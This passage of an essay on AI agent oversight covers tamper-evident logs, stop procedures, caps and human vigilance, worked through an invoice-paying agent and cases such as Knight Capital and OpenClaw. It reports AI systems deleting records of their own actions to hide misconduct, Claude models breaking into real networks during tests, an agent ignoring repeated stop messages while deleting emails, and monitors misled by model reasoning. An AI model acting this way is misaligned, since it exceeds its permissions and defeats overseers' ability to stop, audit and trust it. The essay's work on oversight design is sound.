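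A forger could still alter any entries made since the last delivery, which means up to an hour of the log if deliveries are hourly. The recipient could be an auditor, or the company and the software firm could each hold a copy, since they would be on opposite sides of many disputes and would have little reason to help each other falsify the record.

To prove that the October payment belongs to a hash chain of a million entries, the company would have to hand over all the later entries too, including other suppliers' invoices. A Merkle tree avoids this. The program hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this with the new results until one value remains, called the root. The company deposits the root with the auditor.

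Take a log of eight entries. To prove that entry 3 is in it, the company supplies the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the hash covering entries 1 and 2, and the hash covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor then

- hashes entry 3;
- combines the result with the hash of entry 4, to get the value for entries 3 and 4;
- combines that with the hash covering entries 1 and 2, to get the value for the first four entries;
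- combines that with the hash covering entries 5 to 8, and compares the result with the deposited root.

If the two match, entry 3 was in the log when the company deposited the root. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings take a log from one entry to just over a million, so a proof for a log that size needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Public logs of website security certificates already use such trees on a far larger scale.

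None of this shows that an entry was true when the program wrote it, or that the log was complete. If the agent wrongly reports that an invoice matched its purchase order, the chain will preserve the false report. A payment that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the chain. The company therefore needs an independent record to compare with the log. If the log lists 400 payments for one day and the bank statement lists 401, somebody has to explain the difference.

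Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) describes models that deleted or changed records of their own actions to conceal misconduct. Logging therefore has to be outside the agent's reach. For the invoice-paying agent, the company can put a small separate program, called a gateway, between the agent and the bank. The gateway records each command before passing it on, then records the bank's reply when it arrives. An entry with no reply points to a payment that failed or got stuck halfway. The agent has no login to the log, and the gateway does not forward a payment if it cannot write the entry. The drawback of this last rule is that a full disk could stop the company from paying anyone.

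A gateway records only what passes through it. If the agent finds another credential, as the PocketOS agent did, it can bypass the gateway and act without being logged. Narrow permissions and reliable logs therefore depend on each other.

### Who holds the log

The party with the best copy of a log often has the most to lose from it. This caused trouble in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a driver-assistance system.

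On 25 April 2019 George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph (100 km/h), according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The car had Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs a driver to supervise it. The Tesla hit a parked Chevrolet, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a report on the website CarComplaints. The Chevrolet struck a couple standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

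The car had recorded data around the collision. Within minutes, it sent the data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. In the litigation, Tesla said it did not have this data. An expert for the plaintiffs eventually recovered the data and traces of the upload from the memory of the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla then acknowledged having a copy on its servers. A lawyer for the company later called its handling of the data clumsy but denied any impropriety.

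In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to the driver. Most of the award, $200 million, was punitive damages, meant to punish and deter. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, compensation was $23.1 million for Angulo and $19.5 million for the estate of Benavides. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions suggestions that data was deleted in its discussion of the punitive award. Jurors do not publish their reasons, so it is impossible to tell how much, if any, of the $200 million was due to the missing record.

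Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. Tesla indicated it would appeal. The company claims that a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, 2026). That limit would reduce the total, including the $42.6 million Tesla owes in compensation, to about $170 million.

The plaintiffs were lucky that the car's computer survived, with readable traces in its memory, until somebody examined it properly. The invoice-paying company should not depend on such luck. Its contract with the software firm can require the gateway to send both parties a copy of every log entry as it is written, so that each has a complete log and neither has to ask the other for evidence in a dispute.

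A company can also hold a complete record and still give a regulator an incomplete account. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to reach its safe state by pulling over, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise had video of the dragging but left the dragging out of its crash report to NHTSA. Employees had connection problems when they tried to show officials the video, and did not describe the dragging aloud. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. In November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

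A firm rule about disclosure might have made a difference, but a hash chain would not have, since nobody had altered the video. The rule could require the operator to hand over the raw record from a few minutes before an incident until the vehicle's final stop, without choosing which part matters. For the invoice agent, the operator would hand over every entry from the first unusual payment until the queue is on hold. Because the entries are numbered, the recipient can see whether any are missing from the middle.

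### Privacy and storage

Storage is a weak objection in the running example. At 1,000 invoices a day and ten 2-kilobyte entries per invoice, the log grows by 20 megabytes a day, or about 7 gigabytes a year. Adding a 1-megabyte copy of every invoice brings the total to roughly 370 gigabytes a year, which still fits on one inexpensive drive. The objection is stronger for a fleet of cars with several cameras each. There it makes sense to keep full video only around unusual events, although someone has to define "unusual" in advance.

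Privacy is a harder problem because the log also contains information about the clerk. Nannini and colleagues say data protection law already applies to finance agents because invoices contain information about employees and suppliers. The number of seconds an invoice spent on screen is useful evidence after an incident, but recording it every day also shows in detail how fast a named person works. The company can replace names with staff numbers, keep the key with someone outside the accounts department, and allow access to the key only after an incident. For high-risk systems in the workplace, Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before they start using the system.

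Data protection law may require a company to delete personal data, but removing an entry breaks the chain. The usual solution is to keep personal details in a separate store and put only their hash in the chain. The company can then delete the details without breaking the chain. It should add a long random number to the details before hashing them, and delete that number too. Otherwise somebody could hash every plausible name until one matched. After the deletion, the log still proves that an entry existed, but nobody can check what it contained.

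Deleting logs early can destroy evidence before a lawsuit begins. The families sued Tesla in 2021 and 2022, two to three years after the crash, by which time a log kept for six months would have been deleted. One compromise is to delete the details of routine payments after a year or two, but to keep all records connected with a complaint from the moment it arrives.

### A log that nobody reads

Between January and July 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during cyber security tests. In each test, the model was asked to find a piece of secret information on a simulated network and told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Although the transcripts recorded what the models did, nobody noticed the break-ins for months.

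Anthropic began reviewing its test runs on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 runs and had identified three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. The two victims it had been able to contact had not detected the activity. Anthropic accepted that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

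The evidence had been available for about three months, and finding it took a day once somebody asked the right question. Anthropic later explained that the search, which relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, had missed a batch from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that batch in August while collecting material for METR's independent investigation of the incidents. It contained a fourth break-in, from January. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model in this case tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it, and the session ended only when the model had used up its computing budget.

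By August, the January transcript was older than the AI Act's six-month minimum retention period. A company that deleted its logs as soon as that period expired would have lost the transcript before anyone knew to look for it.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is a sensible way to search large logs, because Claude only has to review the entries that a simple scan flags. Its weakness is that Claude never reviews any incidents the scan misses.

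### What happened and why

A common objection is that a log shows what a system did but not why. For an agent built on a language model, the log can include the reasoning the model writes before it acts, but Anthropic's experience suggests caution in treating this text as an explanation. In July the company wrote that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It based this conclusion largely on the models' reasoning, which described the internet as simulated. In its later assessment, the company withdrew the conclusion and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs from what the model wrote.

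The new view came from a method that depends on good logs. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the recorded transcript, changed some of the evidence and checked whether it acted differently. When they made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that the environment was real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

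In one incident, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. In its July report, Anthropic treated this as a hopeful sign. But when researchers used the same method to re-run the model from points in the transcript, it continued the attack most of the time, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. Even a complete log of the original run could not have shown how often the model would continue.

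The objection is therefore right about the log on its own. But if the log contains the full input and the exact model version, investigators can test explanations by experiment, which they usually can't do with a human employee. The model must still be available for this, and METR asks for outside investigators to have access to it. If the software firm retires the model a month after the disputed payment, nobody will be able to run the version recorded in the log. The company's contract with the firm should state how long old versions will be kept.

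In many disputes, a court may need little evidence of why an AI agent acted. To decide whether an agent exceeded its authority in paying a supplier, for example, the court may need only the command, the permission and the account number.

### What overseers should see while the system runs

A log can also help before anything reaches court, if overseers see the important parts in time. A Mondaq article on agent governance calls it an "audit illusion" to believe that they can read the whole log, because an agent can produce entries faster than any team can review them. It recommends software that detects unusual patterns and sorts alerts by urgency, as well as agents that only monitor other agents.

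Monitoring agents can be misled too. Anthropic's tests found that monitors reviewing a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. For the invoice agent, it seems wise to base alerts mainly on commands and results, and to use the agent's own account of its work as background.

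The clerk needs a few figures, each beside its normal value. On the morning when several suppliers changed their invoice layouts, the clerk's screen would show the figures below after two hours, assuming the agent works steadily through an eight-hour day and the average payment is €40.

| Figure | Normal morning | Morning of the new layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices handled | 250 | 250 |
| Paid so far (daily limit €40,000) | €9,800 | €7,000 |
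| Referred to the clerk | 5 | 75 |
| Checked by the clerk | 5 | 12 |
| Waiting | 0 | 63 |

The last row shows a growing queue of invoices that, at ten minutes each, would already take the clerk ten and a half hours to clear. The first two rows look harmless, and the amount paid is even lower than usual. If the accounts manager sees these figures at eleven o'clock, they can pause the agent or find a second person to help. Otherwise, the department might not discover the backlog until the end of the day.

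Some problems appear only across many entries. For instance, a run of payments just below €5,000 to the same supplier may indicate split invoices. The screen should therefore also show how payment patterns change over weeks, and any change in the agent's version or permissions.

The display should show the agent's current mode, such as running, paused or on hold, and the time of the latest log entry. If the gateway crashes, the figures stop changing, and the clerk can mistake this for a period with no invoices. A warning after two minutes without an entry would alert the clerk that the display is out of date. To avoid false alarms when there are no invoices to pay, the gateway can write a short entry every minute to confirm that it is still working.

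## How fast must a person be able to stop the system?

An alert is useful only if somebody can act on it before the harm is done. The time available depends on how fast the harm grows, and a company can work this out before it switches the agent on.

### The time budget

Stopping a system takes five steps. Software or a person detects that something is wrong, the overseer notices the alert, the overseer decides what to do, the command reaches the system, and the system halts. A human stop arrives in time only if

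detection + notice + decision + transmission + halting < time until the harm is done

Suppose an update to the accounting software duplicates last month's purchase orders. Every check passes, and the invoice-paying agent starts paying last month's invoices again, at €800 every three seconds. The times below are invented but plausible for a clerk who is busy with something else.

| Step | What happens | Time | Paid out meanwhile |
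|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring software flags the repeated amounts | 15 s | €4,000 |
| Notice | The clerk reads the alert | 60 s | €16,000 |
| Decision | The clerk compares several payments with last month's | 150 s | €40,000 |
| Transmission | The clerk logs in to the bank and suspends the agent's login | 60 s | €16,000 |
| Halting | The bank finishes the payments it has already accepted | 15 s | €4,000 |
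| Total | | 300 s | €80,000 |

Without any other limit, the five-minute stop costs €80,000. But the bank also enforces the daily cap of €40,000. It refuses the 51st payment, 150 seconds after the fault began, while the clerk is still comparing invoices. The general rule is

loss = the smaller of (rate of loss × stop time) and the cap

A human stop reduces the loss only if it takes effect within 150 seconds, which is the cap divided by the rate. If the company tells the clerk to stop the system first and investigate afterwards, the decision time falls to 30 seconds. Adding a stop button cuts transmission to 15 seconds. The whole stop would then take 135 seconds and the loss would be €36,000, which is €4,000 less than with the cap alone. Against a fault this fast, lowering the cap would help far more than speeding up the clerk.

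The cap may not stop a slow fault. If the agent makes one wrong €800 payment every ten minutes, the company loses €38,400 in an eight-hour day without reaching the cap. A clerk who stops the agent after an hour limits the loss to €4,800, so the company needs a clerk as well as the cap.

The rule leaves out two features of a daily cap. Legitimate payments count towards it, so if the agent has already paid €9,800 when the fault starts, the bank stops it after another €29,600, and suppliers due to be paid later that day go unpaid. The cap also resets at midnight, so the agent can lose another €40,000 if nobody has dealt with the fault by the next morning. Reaching the cap should therefore suspend the agent until a person has looked at it.

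### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because a program kept sending orders to the market after it should have stopped. The program contained no AI model, but the failure is one of the best documented cases of people trying to stop a fast automated system. This account follows the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

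Knight's router split each customer order into smaller orders for the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, unused since 2003, which relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened, orders carrying that flag reached the eighth server, where Power Peg kept sending smaller orders after the customer orders were complete. Knight made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes from 212 customer orders. It was left with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold.

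Knight had a chance to detect the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. The position was also in an account that collected unmatched trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where it came from.

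Knight therefore spent most of the 45 minutes on diagnosis. It had no procedure for such an incident, and its technology team searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. While attempting a repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so further customer orders triggered it there too. The team could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause, and the SEC concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to do so.

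A cap would have been faster than any of them. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, and at that pace an enforced limit would have stopped the router within the first second. The account also held ordinary positions, so a workable limit might have had to be higher, but the router would have reached even $100 million in about 41 seconds. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups but had not built one for the router.

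### What trading firms must build

Knight had broken Rule 15c3-5, the SEC's market access rule, which had been in effect since July 2011. The rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers to have controls that reject orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, or that look erroneous or duplicated. Brokers must keep the financial controls under their direct and exclusive control. The rule relies on caps and rejected orders, and does not mention a kill switch.

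A cap can formally satisfy such a rule and still be useless. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that supervises American brokers, lists unreasonable capital thresholds among the faults found at firms, along with leaving some types of order out of the checks. Knight had made the second mistake. Its price control did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, as the 212 orders were.

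The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, also requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. Its requirements cover every step of the time budget.

| Step | Requirement in RTS 6 |
|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring systems raise alerts within five seconds of the event |
| Notice | The trader in charge and an independent risk function both monitor trading in real time |
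| Decision | The firm has a policy on when to use the kill function |
| Transmission | Compliance staff can always reach someone with access to the kill function, or have access themselves |
| Halting | The firm can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders on every trading venue |
| Cap | Software blocks orders of excessive price, value or volume, and disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions |
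| Restart | A designated member of staff re-enables the strategy |

The caps are necessary because even a five-second alert is slow for a trading system. At Knight's average pace, the firm would have taken on about $12 million of unwanted positions before anyone received the alert. The kill function also cancels only unexecuted orders. Once a trade is complete, the firm owns the position and has to manage it, which is why RTS 6 separately requires arrangements for outstanding positions.

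In a February 2026 briefing, available from the Dutch regulator AFM, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) says that a trader must not be able to override a "hard block", either by changing its settings or by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones that stay below the limit. ESMA also recommends "soft blocks", which trigger at a lower threshold and can be overridden if the trader takes an active step, such as entering the order again.

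For the invoice agent, the company could set a soft block at €30,000 and leave the hard block at €40,000. In the duplicated-invoice fault, the warning would come less than 40 seconds before the hard block, too late to be of much use. With a slow fault, the clerk could have hours to respond.

ESMA also expects a firm that buys its trading software from a supplier to help set the limits, and holds the firm responsible for them. The invoice-paying company should likewise help set its system's limits and take responsibility for them. If only the supplier can stop the system, the transmission step includes a phone call to the supplier's support desk.

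### How long people take to respond

Experiments with drivers give the best evidence on how long people need to take over from a machine. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 people in a simulated self-driving car on a motorway at about 113 km/h. The car occasionally prompted them to take control, never in an emergency, and they could respond when they felt ready. The median time was about four and a half seconds when they were watching the road and about six when they were reading a magazine, but individual times ranged from about two seconds to about 26.

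The averages are lower when the situation is urgent. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time From Automated Driving* and found average take-over times of around three seconds. Drivers took longer when holding a device such as a phone. The spread also grew with the average, so conditions that slow a typical driver slow the slowest drivers even more.

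The spread of takeover times matters more than the average when setting how much time to allow, because if a car gives its driver only the median time, half of all takeovers come too late. The figures are probably optimistic, since volunteers in a simulator are awake and expect to be asked to take over, while real overseers have lapses of attention. Drivers also need longer to understand the traffic than to put their hands on the wheel.

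UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for cars that keep their lane on motorways without constant supervision, does not rely on the driver to take over. When the driver must take over, the car issues a transition demand and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing to a standstill with the hazard lights on. Unless there is a severe failure, the manoeuvre may start no earlier than ten seconds after the demand. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the amended regulation allows, the car covers about 360 metres in that time. Some takeovers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took more than twenty seconds, so the car must be able to reach a safe state without the driver.

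The clerk is likely to be slower than a driver, since spotting a duplicate invoice takes more than a glance. But the company can have the invoice agent stop before it alerts the clerk, since holding a payment queue for ten minutes harms almost nobody. A car alerts the driver first because stopping on a motorway is dangerous.

### Stopping an agent by chat message

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked it to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and to wait for her instruction before acting. This had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its earlier context. According to Yue, this made it lose the instruction to wait, and it then started deleting emails.

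Yue watched this on a phone. The developer Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post with a description of the screenshots. At 6:01 pm Yue wrote "Do not do that", a minute later "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running delete commands. Yue finally ran to the Mac mini running the agent and, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, stopped it by killing the relevant processes.

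Detection, notice and decision had taken very little time, but the failure was in transmission. Killing the process did not depend on the model, but the stop messages went through the same chat as Yue's other requests. Unless the software recognised a stop message as a command, the model had to interpret it like any other text.

Tom's Hardware reports that, according to commenters, OpenClaw already had a hard-coded stop command, the single word "stop". If so, Yue had an override but used the wrong words. The notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) list new stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" (with or without exclamation marks), "do not do that", and stop words in several other languages. The notes do not mention Yue. According to the notes, the phrase must be the whole message, so "Stop don't do anything" would probably still fail.

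This is an improvement, but a list of phrases is a poor emergency control. People under stress do not choose their words carefully, and they shouldn't have to remember which ones work. A button in the app that triggers the same hard-coded command would avoid the problem.

It would still not help if the agent's computer had lost its connection to the chat service. Krebs on Security (2026) points out that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life. Every account it can reach offers another way to stop it. Yue could perhaps have used the phone to revoke the agent's access in the email account's settings. The agent would have kept sending delete commands, but the mail server would have rejected them.

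### Four rules for the stop

The stop signal needs a separate channel that does not pass through the model or depend on the machine the agent runs on. A button on the clerk's screen can suspend the invoice agent's login at the bank, and the bank's emergency phone line can serve as a backup. The agent must not have permission to restore its own login.

The company also has to define the safe state in advance. "Payments on hold" is too vague, because a stop can interrupt a payment halfway. If the bank has accepted a payment but the accounting software has not yet recorded it, the invoice still looks unpaid when the agent restarts, and the agent pays it again. In a safe state, the agent's login is suspended, the bank has cancelled every payment it has not yet sent, and somebody has checked the outcome of each payment for which the gateway logged a command but no reply. Giving every payment a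 unique reference also helps, because the bank can then refuse a second payment with the same reference.

A named person must be entitled to stop the agent without asking anyone, and somebody else should approve the restart. The two decisions carry very different risks. Suppose that holding the queue for an hour costs €100 in staff time and annoyed suppliers, while investigating first risks the full €40,000. Stopping is worthwhile if

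probability of a real fault > cost of stopping ÷ loss avoided = 100 ÷ 40,000 = 0.25%

The clerk should therefore stop the agent even on weak evidence, and the company must not blame the clerk for false alarms. A mistaken restart lets the fault resume with a fresh cap, so the finance director should approve a restart only after someone has found the cause. But if the agent stops ten times a day, the hour-long holds no longer fit into the working day, and people will start to ignore the alerts.

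Finally, actions should be reversible where possible. The company can often arrange this by adding a delay. Suppose the bank holds each of the agent's payments for 30 minutes before sending it, and the clerk can cancel everything in the queue. With a delay, the loss rule becomes

loss = the smaller of (rate of loss × (stop time − delay)) and the cap, or zero if the stop time is shorter than the delay

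The original five-minute stop now costs nothing, because all 50 payments that the agent submitted before it reached the cap are still waiting. Suppliers receive their money half an hour later, which they will hardly notice. This delay is probably the best value of the measures discussed here for the invoice agent. It makes no difference, though, if the fault goes unnoticed for 40 minutes, because by then the bank has sent ten minutes' worth of payments and the loss is the full €40,000.

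Operators also need to stop the system before they try to reverse a change. Knight tried to fix its router by rolling back to older software while the router was still trading, which spread the fault to seven more servers.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that overseers can intervene in their operation or halt them in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

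Article 14 sets no maximum time for stopping the system and does not require a separate channel for doing so. A provider could read it as allowing a stop that takes five minutes, or one that works by chat message. A regulator could reasonably reply that the article also requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It would be hard to argue that a stop meets this requirement if it consistently comes after the harm. But the regulator and provider would be arguing about this after an accident, whereas a trading firm can check in an afternoon whether its alerts arrive within five seconds.

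Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to agents, which are meant to operate largely without people. According to ESMA's briefing, AI-based trading is currently outside the Act's high-risk category, so the most detailed stopping rules, those for automated trading, come from financial law. The invoice agent probably falls under neither set of rules, but the company's contract with the software firm could take much of its wording from RTS 6.

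### Approval, interruption or automatic halt

A company can require a person to approve each action beforehand, let the agent act while a person watches and can interrupt it, or have software halt the agent when a condition is met. These options differ mainly in speed and cost.

| Method | Time available to the person | Cost for the invoice agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | As long as the person takes | Ten minutes of a clerk's time per invoice | The work piles up, and people approve without reading |
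| Interruption | Only until the harm is done | One clerk and a good display | Too slow for fast faults |
| Automatic halt | None needed | Writing and maintaining the limits | Catches only what somebody anticipated, and sometimes stops good work |

Prior approval looks safest because nothing happens until a person agrees, so it makes sense to keep it for the few actions whose harm would be large or permanent, such as payments above €5,000 and new bank details. If the clerk had to approve all 1,000 invoices a day, the work would take 167 hours, or the full working day of about 21 clerks, and the company would have no reason to use an agent.

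Automatic halting suits actions that are individually small but fast. RTS 6 uses it for strategies that repeat themselves, and Regulation 157 for drivers who do not respond. The company could program the agent's login to lock after, say, 20 payments in a minute. The agent normally pays 1,000 invoices in eight hours, or about two a minute. The duplicated invoices arrive at 20 a minute, so the login would lock after the first minute, when the agent had paid out €16,000. A limit of ten a minute would halve that amount but cause more false stops when invoices arrive in a batch.

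Interruption by a person covers what remains. That may seem a modest role, but no list of automatic conditions is ever complete.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

Stopping a system can itself cause harm. The Cruise taxi dragged the pedestrian while pulling over to reach its safe state, and the Waymo cars that stopped during the power cut blocked traffic. A trading firm that disconnects from the market still holds its positions while prices move, and an aircraft in flight has nowhere to pull over.

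The objection is correct, and the rules for trading firms take it into account. RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, and to test its arrangements every year. Designers of other systems can similarly define more than one safe state. After a collision, for example, the right state for a car may be to stay where it is until a person has looked underneath. Designers should also consider what happens when every unit stops at once, because a hundred stationary taxis can block a fire engine where one would only be a nuisance.

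When there is no safe way to stop a system, the override must hand control to a person or another system that is ready before the first one gives it up. This is much more demanding than providing a stop button, because a person taking over needs both time and skill. The results of the takeover experiments are discouraging for such systems, and a simpler automatic backup is likely to be a better first resort than a person who hasn't been paying attention.

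Stopping the invoice agent causes little trouble for the first few hours, but if invoices stay on hold for a few days, suppliers may stop deliveries or charge interest. The safe state therefore needs a time limit and a manual procedure for urgent invoices, which the clerk has to remember how to carry out.

### Harm that nobody can interrupt

The other objection is that stop switches and rollbacks fail when they are needed most, against actions that are very fast or impossible to undo. The PocketOS agent deleted the company's database in nine seconds. An alert that took the full five seconds RTS 6 allows would have left someone four seconds to read it, understand it and act. An instant bank transfer in euros reaches the payee within ten seconds, and getting the money back generally requires the payee's consent. Once an outsider has read a confidential contract, nobody can undo the disclosure.

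For these actions, a human stop offers very little protection, and a company that lists one as its main safeguard is deceiving itself. The time budget helps identify such actions in advance. If the harm is complete before a person could finish the first two steps, the company has to choose between prior approval, a cap low enough that it can afford to lose the whole amount, and a delay that gives people time to act. If it can use none of these, it should not permit the agent to take the action.

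Stop switches still have a use, because many failures are slow and some are too unusual for anyone to have set a limit for them. Suppose that, because an old purchase order was never closed, the agent starts paying €200 a day to a listed supplier from which the company has ordered nothing since the spring. Each payment is below every threshold, the supplier is on the list and the log is in order. Only a clerk who finds the payments odd and is allowed to stop the agent on suspicion is likely to end them.

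## Do people notice the errors they are asked to watch for?

A clerk who may stop the agent on suspicion can do so only after noticing something suspicious. Experiments since the 1940s show that competent people miss many of the errors they are looking for, and recent studies of people supervising AI agents have found the same.

### Why competent people miss errors

One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced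 radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

The suggestions did not come from a real AI product, so the figures do not carry over directly to practice, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. A product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably soon lose its users' trust. Users would have less reason to doubt a more reliable product, so the bias could be stronger in a real clinic, although it would matter less often.

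Teaching people about AI does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the ChatGPT advice for one group, whose diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone is evidently not enough.

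The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. The company is encouraging approval if the clerk can approve an invoice with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it.

Attention also declines during a long watch. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

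Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones because people who seldom find anything get used to answering "no". In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched simulated baggage images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

This means overseers catch a smaller share of errors as a system improves, but improvement can still reduce the number they miss. At Wolfe's rates, a system that makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases would have 16 go uncaught, while one that makes ten would have three.

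### Watching an agent at work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people supervise a coding agent. Each of 36 participants used the agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that an automatic check caught in two, and had a defect that the check missed in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

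Participants failed to fix the hidden defect in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they did not. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, although these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For the invoice agent, this suggests choosing an overseer with expertise in invoices over one with expertise in AI.

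A better display may not help much. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues redesigned a web-browsing agent's screen to show the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). Their 12 participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and those who missed an error were more confident than before. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

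In an earlier round of the same research, a participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two. This is another reason to base the clerk's screen on the bank's records.

Human supervision can still be useful. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent on websites whose designs try to manipulate users, for example with hidden terms. Supervision reduced the chance of falling for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, largely because participants were cautious and often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. But the screen changed too quickly for some participants to notice every action the agent took.

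### How people handle permission requests

Many agents ask the user for permission before they act. After dozens of requests, people may approve without reading, which researchers call approval fatigue. The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

If 97% of the requests are safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%, so a 97% approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

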